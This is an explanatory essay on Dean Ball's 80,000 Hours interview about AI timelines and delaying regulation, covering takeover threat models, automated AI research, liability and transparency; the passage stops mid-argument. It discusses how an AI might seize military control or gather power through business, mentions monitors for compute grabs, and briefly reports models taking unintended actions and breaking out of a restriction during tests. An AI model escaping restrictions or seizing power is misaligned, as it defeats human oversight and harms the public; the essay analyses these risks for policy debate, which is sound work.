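# Dean Ball on the 80,000 Hours podcast: expecting transformative AI while delaying its regulation

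## The interview and the future Dean Ball expects

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on AI policy and the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 AI strategy. He expects AI to surpass the best human minds, probably within about ten years, and he opposes most of the binding rules others have proposed for the companies building it. Rob Wiblin spent almost three hours questioning him about these two views in episode 230 of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers addressing large global problems. Wiblin recorded the interview on 24 September 2025, and the episode came out on 10 December.

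Ball came to AI from general policy work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball*, a staff profile, lists senior positions at the Hoover Institution, the Manhattan Institute and the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation. He left that career to write about AI full time and launched his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in January 2024. It gained readers largely through his early criticism of SB 1047, the California bill on frontier AI safety that the state's governor vetoed that year. After the 2024 election, he published a list of what he thought the next administration should do. People about to join the government contacted him, and he became senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Wiblin says he spent five months there, but Ball said four in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave just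 after leaving. When he spoke to Wiblin, he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He later moved to OpenAI.

Ball expects transformative AI but wants to delay its regulation, which is an unusual combination. Wiblin says the best single predictor of someone's opinions on AI governance is often how plausible they find a loss of control over AI. People who expect very powerful systems soon tend to want rules early, while those who oppose rules tend to see AI as just another tool. Ball finds this sorting "deeply obnoxious". He argues online with optimists who dismiss every worry, but he also calls most regulatory proposals premature. The future he expects helps explain how he holds both positions, because it differs in several ways from the one most advocates of early regulation have in mind.

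### Superintelligence within 20 years

Ball defines superintelligence as AI that is robustly better than the best humans in all cognitive domains. He thinks narrow versions already exist, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Evo, which analyses DNA sequences. Each outperforms people at a single kind of task. He puts the chance of general superintelligence arriving within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%", and thinks the field is on course to get there in five to ten years, perhaps a little longer. He expects AI to overtake the best humans one to ten years after the interview, depending on the subject. It had arguably already overtaken the average human in many subjects.

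Ball disagrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the early debate, about what a superintelligent system could do. Ball doubts that it would be godlike, able to design nanomachines by thought alone and do anything it liked in the physical world. He says intelligence isn't enough to solve some problems, which also require experiments, equipment and access to the world, and those take time.

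Ball said in the interview that AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He gave no date, but thought it would take no new architecture, only search and stronger versions of the reasoning models of the day, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the result.

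Few people had expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasts on the site Metaculus were still for about 2035 just before the announcement, and for the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Ball had predicted a much earlier date, but his account of the method holds up less well. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and steering the work towards the right analogue of it, after which Claude proposed one decisive step after another. That sounds more like invention than a search through combinations. Developers publish too little about their models for outsiders to say whether anything important in the architecture had changed.

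A proof is also the kind of work AI does best, because a machine can check it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, concluded that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Ball's definition of superintelligence also covers many abilities that have no such test, such as political judgement. The result therefore makes his timetable look cautious for mathematics but is weak evidence about those other abilities.

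### Why Ball doubts a takeover

A rogue AI is one that escapes human control and pursues its own goals against human interests. Ball thinks the odds of one turning on humanity are quite low but above zero. Later in the interview, he adds that somebody would probably have to build it on purpose.

Part of Ball's reasoning is that owners are slow to connect and replace their factories, weapons and laboratories. Stories of an overnight takeover depend on a clever system being able to act through all of these at once. The US has nuclear submarines that will not retire until the 2050s. Military hardware comes from many vendors, and much of it cannot exchange data. Anduril, a defence company, sells a common software layer meant to fix this, but Ball guesses that even if it succeeds, connecting everything will take 15 to 20 years or more.

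Ball also argues from incentives. He thinks an AI of roughly human ability that wanted resources and power would go into business. He says companies have been the most successful conquerors of the modern era, whereas wars are expensive and leave the two sides jointly poorer. He adds that individuals and societies seem to be at their smartest when they look for positive-sum arrangements, in which everyone gains. He therefore thinks a power-seeking AI would try to create a great deal of economic value.

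This is the weaker half of his case. Companies trade instead of seizing what they want partly because states punish theft and violence, and no company is strong enough to ignore the state. An AI system that could ignore the state would not be deterred in the same way, and Ball gives no reason to think it would still prefer trade. He also concedes that he does not expect anyone to solve the alignment problem (making an AI system's goals match what its makers intend) once and for all, and that a prosperous world with aligned AI would be very hard to tell apart from one without it. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his confidence. If he is right, years of good economic results would be poor evidence that the systems were safe.

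Ball expects a stranger and more gradual change than a rebellion. Financial journalists write about "the market" as if it were a person, saying for example that the bond market is protesting against tariffs. The market isn't a person, but it has incentives that analysts can model, and it puts pressure on governments. Ball thinks AIs may become a similar "meta character", with a profile that humans only partly write, whether or not anyone solves alignment. He is unsure whether to call this a loss of control. In one sense, he says, humanity lost control of technology 200 years ago, or 50,000. Someone who saw the first iPhone in 2007 could not easily have predicted Uber, or the presidency of Donald Trump, which Ball regards as in many ways a consequence of the iPhone.

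Wiblin offered a scenario that needs no uprising. Armies might hand most of their decisions to AI because rivals who did so would react faster than any human staff. If one unified system then ran most of a country's military, it could stage a coup and would be very hard to remove. Ball replied that during his months in government, the trouble was getting the armed forces to use AI at all. He thinks human oversight of weapons is among the easier subjects for international agreement, and that no leader in a democracy would have a motive to give up command. Wiblin pointed out that a government could hand over decisions about old submarines without replacing the submarines. Ball granted this, but called it unwise and doubted it would happen. His argument then rests on a prediction that people will be sensible, rather than on the slow replacement of equipment. Ball admitted that autocracies are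 harder to predict, and Wiblin observed that an obedient AI army would suit anyone who wanted to seize power and keep it.

Later, discussing policy, Ball said that if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions, a global pause on AI development would follow. He thought looser assumptions would still lead to a regime that treats computing power like uranium, with licences for large purchases and surveillance of all the world's computing hardware. He considers the drawbacks enormous: global governance, limits on what people may do with their own computers, and far more intrusion into private life.

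Wiblin did not accept that the choice is so stark. He puts the risk of a rogue AI scenario at around 10%, and he chose that level deliberately. At 99%, nothing but a long halt would seem worth discussing. At 10%, the danger is large enough to spend money and effort on, but other risks and freedoms still weigh heavily, so the sensible response is a set of moderate measures. He listed several:

- research into the inner workings of models, known as mechanistic interpretability
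- technical work on alignment
- possible requirements on the data that go into training
- transparency rules for the companies
- AI monitors that watch other AIs for attempts to grab computing power

Ball agreed that all of these would help in a wide range of futures, but he argued that rogue AI resembles nuclear weapons, in that one malicious builder could do catastrophic damage. Moderate steps at a few companies would therefore not be enough, and something like the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to follow. Wiblin replied that well-behaved models with more computing power might contain a weaker rogue one. Neither man claimed to know whether attack or defence has the advantage, and both worried about a pandemic, since more computing power does not obviously stop a virus. By the end, they still largely agreed on some supervision of the frontier developers, the companies that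 build the most capable general models, in the hope that good practice spreads from them to most of the others. Ball supported this because he regards misuse as an obvious threat, and his reasoning did not depend on believing in rogue AI.

Later events have made it harder to be confident in his low estimate, but they haven't refuted it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Nobody had set out to build a disobedient system, which counts against the idea that bad behaviour needs a malicious developer, though breaking out of a restriction is far less serious than becoming an enemy of humanity. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His warning is a forecast, as Ball's estimate is, but he specialises in the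 technical problem, and Ball had said that the technical trend did not point that way.

### Automated research and its limits

Much of the fear of sudden change comes from a feedback loop. Once AI can do nearly all the work of an AI company, each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Wiblin noted that opinions range from no effect to 10 or 20 years of progress in a week or a month.

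Ball accepted the first part of this account. He said developers had used current models to build their successors since at least GPT-4, and that the practice had become far more useful in the preceding two years. He also thought that models able to write code, run many experiments and recover from routine problems were close. But he expected something less than an explosion.

Research needs people, or systems, that can form a large hypothesis about the world and pursue it for weeks or months. Ball thought no model was close to doing this, so he expected humans to keep that role for a while and also to review experiments that use expensive computing time. Computing power is scarce, and automated researchers run on the same chips as the experiments they propose. Ball expected the shortage to last at least five years and quite possibly ten.

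He also expects diminishing returns, and on this he disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for predicting very fast AI progress. In Ball's telling, Kokotajlo treats the supply of possible improvements to algorithms as close to infinite. Ball thinks researchers have already found many of the easy ones. Progress on any one technique tends to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Automation would speed up progress along each curve, but every curve would still flatten, and somebody would still have to find the next one. Ball said he was highly uncertain about what happens once fully automated researchers exist.

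The best outside evidence on the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The measured speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

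In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, under human supervision. So automation had gone well beyond assistance, but people were still in charge, roughly as Ball had pictured the early stage.

A doubling fits what Ball meant by research getting much faster, and it is far short of a decade of progress in a month. But it does not confirm the ceilings he described. Scarce chips and flattening curves would cause a slowdown after the first burst, and one year of acceleration cannot show whether that slowdown is coming. His point about long hypotheses already looks more dated. According to Alpöge's letter, OpenAI announced a related result on 6 October 2026, and by 16 November he and Claude had the generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. A human chose the direction during those six weeks, as Ball would have predicted, but by Alpöge's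 account Claude far outpaced him near the end. As recently as August, Anthropic had described an attempt at the same problem in which Claude failed but improved a lesser result.

If progress at every frontier developer ran at double the earlier speed, advances that would have taken five to ten years would take two and a half to five. Ball had already allowed for some acceleration, so his own dates would move by less than that. Faster research does not affect his argument about physical equipment, since submarines will not wear out any sooner, but it gives governments less time to notice what is happening. Noticing may also be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section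 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What Ball fears

Ball is sceptical about rogue AI, but he worries about other dangers from AI. He considers the use of AI to build a biological weapon an obvious danger, and he scorns the reply that the terrorist, not the AI company, would be liable for the pandemic. He said sarcastically that one could look forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He also told Wiblin that he was very concerned about AI leading to violent conflict between the United States and China, above all if China's leaders came to believe in superintelligence late and felt far behind.

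His deeper worry is about concentrated power. If OpenAI reached a market value of $50 trillion, he said, "that is a really big problem for us". He pointed to South Korea, where by his rough recollection 30 families own companies that make up about 60% of the economy. This worry was part of why he first defended open-source AI, which he hoped would spread the technology widely enough to keep such companies in check. It also follows from his own account of incentives, though he did not draw the connection. An AI that gathers power without violence, by running a very successful business, would produce the kind of concentration he fears.

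Ball thinks optimists who say that AI will go well usually mean that it will raise gross domestic product, and he agrees that it will. He expects output in 2040 to be far higher than today. But he argues that growth has tracked human wellbeing under capitalism because capital needed labour, and that this balance depended on the state of technology, so AI could upset it. In the dark scenario he described to Wiblin, machines do nearly all the cognitive work, including whatever new kinds of work appear. A few people own the AI companies. Others collect rents at protected chokepoints, such as a rule that a human lawyer must appear in court. Most of the rest do things for one another in something like a gift economy: home healthcare, religious practice and sex work.

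Ball has a more hopeful picture of government, in which AI does the administrative work, elected leaders decide only the political questions, and the state is closer to its 18th-century size. Wiblin pressed him on who would hold such a state to account, since citizens lose much of their leverage once a country no longer needs them as workers or soldiers, and a company, oligarchy or government may end up in control. "I am fearful of that for sure," Ball answered. He wants to preserve liberty, agency and private property, but admitted that he does not have all the answers about how to do so and that the change may be beyond anyone's control.

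Ball cited the origins of farming as a precedent. On one reading of the archaeological evidence, hunter-gatherers were taller, were better nourished and had denser bones than the early farmers who replaced them. Agriculture made land enormously valuable, landowners gained dominion over those who worked it, and most people were worse off for a very long time even though the new system produced more. (Ball spoke of the "Neolithic hunter-gatherer era", but archaeologists generally use Neolithic for the age in which farming began.) He said twice that scholars dispute this account and that he is no expert, but he finds himself "rather persuaded". Skeletal evidence can't establish every aspect of how people lived, and a shift that took thousands of years is a loose guide to one that might take twenty. The comparison does support the modest claim that a technology can raise total output and still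 leave the typical person worse off for generations.

Wiblin agreed with the example but used it to object. He suggested that hunter-gatherers might have done well to coordinate and prevent the change, though he conceded that this might also have deprived their descendants of the Industrial Revolution. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had described an attractive society after superintelligence that would not quickly fall apart, and that he found this "very troubling". (The published summary of the episode attributes those words to Ball.) He asked how Ball could share so much of this concern and still oppose most attempts to gain control of the process. Ball began by calling these long-term questions, and Wiblin objected that they could play out over the next few decades. Ball replied that anything beyond about five years counts as long term in AI, and that he had in mind 10 to 15.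 On his own forecast, general superintelligence would probably have arrived by then.

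## Why he would delay most rules

Ball mainly argued that governments could bring about the future they fear by legislating too soon. He accepts "small things now" but no big, ambitious steps, because he thinks nobody yet knows enough about AI or the business growing around it. He gave six reasons for holding back in the interview. Some are much stronger than others, and several support careful drafting more than delay.

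### Laws that are hard to undo

His first reason is path dependency, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones and become hard to undo. His example was open-source AI, models that anyone may download, run and modify. It might be the best check on a few enormously rich companies, but he told Wiblin it might also be "actually terrible". He does not know whether AI companies will sell a standard product, as utilities do, or dominate their market, as Standard Oil once did. A law that crippled open models could remove a vital defence before anyone knew it was needed.

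Legislatures do find it hard to revise laws they have passed. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. But they add that laws blocking regulation are just as hard to reverse. For example, a budget bill in June 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

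Waiting can also create path dependency. A legislature can lift a ban on open models, Ball's own example, but it can't undo a model's release once thousands of people have downloaded it. A company on its way to the $50 trillion valuation he fears would be better able to resist new laws each year.

Ball named two laws that he thinks came too early. He said the European Union passed 110 pages that amounted to "Do a good job with AI". Companies asked what a good job was, the EU asked them what they thought, and he expected this to go on for another half decade. Colorado modelled parts of its SB 205 on the European law, had the same exchange with companies and kept postponing the start date. Ball thinks this happened because policymakers were trying to solve technical problems without involving technical people.

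Winter and Bullock agree that the EU AI Act is too rigid in places. Regulators have wide powers to update its details, but the law itself attaches some of its strictest duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. Developers therefore often can't tell whether changing an existing model creates a new one with a full set of obligations. Still, the exchange that Ball mocks also produced a Code of Practice, under which developers write a safety framework and a report on how each model complies with it. Colorado postponed its law when it proved unworkable. These are clumsy and expensive ways to make law, but in both cases the problems seem to be getting fixed slowly rather than locked in permanently.

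### A technology without a settled shape

Ball's second reason is that AI may change in ways that alter what a good rule would be. A person who climbs into an unfamiliar construction vehicle can recognise the brake and the steering wheel and work out the rest by trial and error. He was confident that GPT-5 Pro, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, could not do this without a lot of special software around it.

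He saw two ways that developers might provide this ability, known as continual learning. They might enlarge the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, to about 50 million tokens (fragments of words). That would be expensive, but the underlying model would stay the same, and Ball thought its governance would not need to differ much. Or they might find an algorithm that lets a model rewrite its own weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Ball said this would pose "a whole different set of risks", but did not specify them. One such risk is that a regulator's tests from before the model's release would soon be out of date, because the model would have changed. Copies working for different customers would also become different from one another.

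The record of forecasting in AI policy supports his position. He said that none of the main policy documents, including his own AI Action Plan, mentioned children's safety, which became a leading public concern in 2025 after lawsuits over teenage suicides. He was wrong to include the EU AI Act among these documents, since it bans certain systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age. Broadly worded laws can sometimes reach harms their drafters did not foresee. Winter and Bullock also cite SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

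This is a good argument against rules that depend on how a model works or how much it costs to train, but a poor one against a duty to report serious accidents, which would be useful whichever form continual learning takes. Ball accepts that some measures are good in either case. His uncertainty helps in choosing between rules, but it doesn't justify having hardly any.

### What he expects from government

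Ball rejects the complaint that governments react instead of anticipating. In a democracy, he said, the government is supposed to respond to the public's impulses. This fits an outlook he takes from the philosophers Michael Oakeshott and Friedrich Hayek, who described a society with no common destination and nobody at the helm. He wants many people to try ambitiously to change the world, and he thinks a restrained state leaves them room to do so. He admits that humanity would probably have died out long ago if everyone were as relaxed as he is about having nobody at the helm.

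He makes an exception for quantum computing. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects digital communication, which Ball called "basically mathematical certainty". The remedy is also clear, since researchers can develop new algorithms, governments can set standards and companies can install them. The US government already has such standards, and Apple's iMessage already uses this kind of encryption. Ball would also have governments act early on biosecurity and cybersecurity, although the threats there are more diffuse. Reacting is therefore only his default, and he drops it when someone can define the threat well enough. It also works only if the first disaster is small enough to learn from, and he considers AI-assisted bioweapons an obvious danger.

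Another reason is that Ball expects AI to change government itself. He said everyone admits that existing institutions are ageing and slow, so it makes little sense to extend them to cover a technology that will soon make better ones possible. He would rather see which new designs become possible, and he has written short stories to help people imagine them. But he also told Wiblin that government would probably lag in adopting AI because of privacy rules, records laws and budgets that don't let agencies move money from salaries to software. If so, the old institutions will still be in charge when very powerful AI arrives, and they will have to approve and fund whatever replaces them.

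He also fears regulatory capture, in which interest groups turn a public body to their own ends. In his example, a state creates a small office to deal with pandemics and other catastrophic risks from frontier models. Once AI threatens teachers' jobs, their unions press the office to consider the risk to children of having too few human teachers. Actors and therapists make similar demands, and the office ends up protecting occupations instead of preventing disasters. As evidence, he cited laws in Nevada and Illinois that, as he described them, allow only humans to provide mental health services. He called this "ugly interest group politics". The summary in Wiblin's forum post mentions bodies "captured by AI interests", but the groups Ball named in this argument want protection from AI.

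The therapy laws are weaker evidence than he suggests. State legislatures passed them without any frontier regulator to capture, so refusing to create one would not have prevented them. Concern for patients could have led to the same laws. Ball conceded that some protections for human workers may prove healthy, and that the politics had been better than he would have predicted two years earlier. His general point about mission creep is still plausible, but the developers may be best placed to capture a regulator, since they have the most money and expertise. He has since joined one of them. Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* introduces him as building a new team that will shape the company's policy on frontier AI.

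### Wiblin's case for acting early

Wiblin said most people worried about AI safety, himself included, want rules in place a couple of years before anyone needs them. Lawmakers who wait until a danger is visible may not have time to set up the staff and procedures to deal with it. Early rules would also let governments learn by doing, much as a technology company releases a product and improves it year after year. And AI will keep changing, so the clear moment Ball is waiting for may never come. Wiblin acknowledged, however, that governments tend to make rules and then fail to adjust them as events unfold.

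Ball replied with his points about reactive government and continual learning. He explained why early rules may be wrong, but not what should happen if the danger arrives before the rules do. His complaints about Europe and Colorado later in the interview are a better answer to the idea of learning by doing, because companies there spent years asking what the law required. He does not seem to need much clarity before supporting a rule. He came to support SB 53 in California partly because the first reasoning models had impressed him, long before the technology had settled.

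Wiblin also challenged Ball's standard of proof. Ball had written that he lets guesses about the future influence his own decisions but wants more confidence before recommending a policy. Wiblin compared this to a doctor who orders extra tests for a patient, partly to avoid blame, but might do nothing in the patient's place. The patient wants the doctor's best judgement, based on everything the doctor knows, including what would be hard to defend.

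Ball said that even as emperor of the world he would not do some of the things he suspects are necessary, because he distrusts his own intuitions and thinks everyone should distrust theirs. He will bet on his forecast in financial markets, since asset prices are easier to predict than the effects of AI agents on society. But he does not think being 60 or 70% confident in a vision of the future is enough to justify policies that affect many people.

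Wiblin asked whether this was a libertarian reluctance to force his views on others or a belief that restraint gives better results on average. Ball said it was both. Someone who objects to coercion on principle can reasonably demand near-certainty, but for someone who wants the best expected result, the confidence required depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If the harm from waiting is large enough, 60% confidence may suffice.

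### When acting early pays

A simple calculation, which neither man offered, makes the trade-off explicit. Acting early is better than waiting if

q·p·H > (1 − q)(1 − r)·L

where:

- q is the chance that the early rule fits the problem
- p is the chance that the harm comes before a later rule could prevent it
- H is the size of the harm
- r is the chance that lawmakers repair a bad rule
- L is the cost of being locked into a bad rule

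The left side is the harm that an early rule is expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected damage from getting stuck with a mistake. Suppose the harm would be twice as bad as lock-in, so that H is 20 and L is 10. Suppose also that q is 0.6, the lower end of the confidence Ball mentioned, although he was talking about his view of the future and not about any particular rule. If the chance of repair is 0.25, the left side is 12p and the right side is 3, so acting early is better when p is above 25%. If the chance of repair is 0.75, the right side falls to 1 and the threshold for p falls to about 8%. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, might raise the chance of repair in this way.

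Whether to act early also depends heavily on how well the rule fits. The table shows how likely early harm must be to justify acting early.

| Chance that the rule fits (q) | Repair unlikely (r = 0.25) | Repair likely (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 3% |

In effect, Ball's points about continual learning and path dependency are arguments that q and r are low, and Wiblin's warning about missed deadlines is an argument that p is high. They could agree on the formula and still disagree about every number in it, but the table shows why the type of rule matters so much. Ball's case is strong against a detailed, permanent rule about model design but weak against a broad rule that expires automatically.

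The formula assumes that a fitting rule imposes no burden and is completely effective, that a bad one is useless, and that a later one is certain to work. It omits what governments learn by enforcing early rules and any lock-in from doing nothing. It also assumes the chances are independent, although a government quick enough to repair bad rules would probably be quick enough to pass good ones later, which would make p lower. Sunset clauses partly avoid that problem because a bad rule expires without anyone having to act, but a good rule may also expire just when people need it.

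### Preparing to regulate

The interview drew little direct rebuttal. Wiblin's post about it on the Effective Altruism Forum still had no comments in June 2026, and the dispute between Mowshowitz and Ball in Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* is about a later tweet. The most useful challenge comes from Winter and Bullock, because they share many of Ball's premises. They accept that AI may soon transform society, that nobody knows how, and that early rules tend to last. They give their own example of premature law, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

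Winter and Bullock reach a different conclusion because they think governments need years to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and write flexible legal powers. Governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response and may overreact. So Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy rules for now but start immediately on reporting by developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and much more hiring. They call the strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of money on it. They argue that even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify the cost, given what is at stake.

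This answers Wiblin's worry about deadlines without anyone having to guess the final rules. It also counts against Ball's reluctance to invest in old institutions. He prefers private governance, in which the government authorises and audits private bodies that oversee AI companies. Winter and Bullock think he is probably right to rely on such bodies at least as much as on law, but they point out that his scheme needs a competent government office to supervise those bodies. That office would also take years to build.

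Capture is harder for Winter and Bullock to deal with. They admit that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and reply that the powers they propose are modest and that elected politicians should keep watch. But politicians can be the problem, as in a 2026 dispute they describe, in which the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. That is sensible, but in doing so they concede part of Ball's point that any public body is part of a government with many other powers and purposes.

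### Technology that is hard to undo

Ball worries most about laws that nobody can reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to the technology itself and favour slowing it down. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

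In their numerical example, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck, which is the old output forgone plus the damage (δ times the new output), minus what the new technology still produces. The discount rate ρ and the growth rates gₒ and gₙ convert these future losses into present value.

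Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should switch over time. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce that chance to about 8%. They assume that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it and that damages would be one to five times output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because it makes the eventual damage larger, while the benefits are so great that a short delay gives up relatively little. If the damages were small, faster growth would favour faster adoption.

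In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulatory sandbox can be better than leaving firms unregulated. Under the sandbox, sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely, while the others must wait until a set date. One could defend the therapy laws that Ball dislikes on these grounds if the states treated them as temporary.

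The model doesn't refute Ball, because its regulator knows roughly where the dangers lie and never gets captured or stuck with a bad rule. It also assumes that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. The paper acknowledges that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, which would favour some experimentation, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Its calculations also require growth below the 4% discount rate, so they cannot represent the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from superintelligence. The model does show that uncertainty and irreversibility, the two ideas at the centre of Ball's case, can justify restraining companies as easily as restraining lawmakers. Ball expects factories and armies to adopt AI slowly, which would provide some of that restraint, but software can spread without waiting for new equipment.

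*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a rule closer to one that Ball might tolerate. In its model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and scaling up is irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on growth that the regulator keeps adjusting as new information arrives. Firms may not exceed the cap, but they may go slower if they privately learn of a danger. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, so it has no reason to abandon the policy later. But the government must be able to measure the technology's scale, understand the evidence and move the cap in time, and Ball doubts that existing institutions can do this.

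## What he would do in the meantime

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball gave a fairly long list of "small things" to do. He preferred measures that would help in many possible futures and was wary of any that assume AI will develop in a particular way. The list includes publishing safety plans, studying the inner workings of models, monitoring how people use them and checking who buys large amounts of computing power. Ball said these measures would be useful even if AI never became more than a very good chatbot.

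The rule is also a political tactic. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and opponents attacked this requirement as science fiction. Ball himself never objected to it much, but he concluded that writing even a little of the rogue AI scenario into a law makes people hostile, and that a bill can achieve most of the same results without it.

The rule considers how many futures a policy would help in, but not how much it would matter in each. A fire escape is useless in almost every future, but builders install them because being without one in a fire would be so bad. A shutdown requirement might be similar. Ball also expects that society will one day have to choose between more safety and faster progress, and his rule doesn't help with that choice.

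### Transparency

Ball wants frontier developers to publish how they measure and reduce catastrophic risks, and what they find. He also supports legal protection for whistleblowers. Publication lets the public and the government see what the companies are doing. It also makes the companies think harder, because the field has few settled standards, and a court deciding whether a company was at fault may compare its conduct with its published plan.

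He would like developers to disclose more about their model specifications, which set out how they intend their models to behave, and about how often the models comply. As with the EU AI Act, it is hard to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which Ball wrote with a Yale law professor, would avoid this question by having companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have discovered. Companies would also report separately on any decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk. Every public model would need an up-to-date specification, but the company could decide what counts as a new model.

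All of this depends on companies looking for dangers and describing them honestly. If courts can use a safety plan against the company that wrote it, the company has a reason to promise little. Ball and Ramakrishnan notice a similar problem with laws that apply only once a developer finds a dangerous property, which give developers a reason not to look. The reporting duty they propose creates the same temptation unless the law also requires certain tests, and Ball wants to postpone detailed rules of that kind.

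Public documents also omit whatever a company considers secret. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a confidential government register to fill this gap. Developers would disclose the size of their most advanced models, the data and computing power that went into them, the tests they ran and the risks they know about. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, so officials could halt its use by suspending its registration. Officials would learn more from the register than from a published plan, but they would also gain a power over developers that Ball would be reluctant to grant.

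Ball thinks there can be too much transparency, though not yet in AI. He gives the example of government, where freedom of information laws can make an official's questions to a chatbot public records, so young staff members use their personal accounts instead.

### Liability

Tort liability is the duty, enforced by lawsuits, to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. Ball told Wiblin that it suits a transitional period in which nobody knows how to govern AI. Under a negligence standard, a company pays only if it took too little care, which a court would judge partly by what its competitors do. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful.

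Wiblin asked what would happen if someone used a company's model to cause a pandemic against the company's wishes. Ball said the company would "quite possibly" be liable, but that it would depend on many facts. A court might ask whether the attacker had broken through the model's safeguards, how they made the pathogen and whether the same information was available elsewhere. Answering these questions would take years and cost millions of dollars.

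His main example of how liability can work is the lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself. By Ball's account, his parents searched his phone for someone who might have encouraged him and found hundreds of exchanges with ChatGPT about suicide, some of which had helped him plan his own. Although AI policy had largely overlooked children's safety, the family could sue without waiting for a new law. OpenAI announced parental controls and a system for identifying users' ages. According to Ball, social media companies refused to make comparable changes for years because a federal law, Section 230, protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post, a protection AI companies lack.

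The case shows that existing law can respond to a harm nobody predicted. It is weaker evidence that lawsuits changed OpenAI's behaviour, because bad publicity and the prospect of new laws pushed the company in the same direction. Ball also points out that protecting children and preventing biological misuse both require real-time monitoring, clear limits and a procedure for alerting someone. The limits are harder to draw for children. A company that catches someone making a bioweapon should obviously call the FBI, but it is less clear whom to call about a suicidal teenager. Lawsuits over ordinary harms may therefore lead companies to build tools that also help prevent catastrophes.

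Ball concedes that liability has a serious weakness. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs it nothing. Suppose that a precaution costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $50 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the gap:

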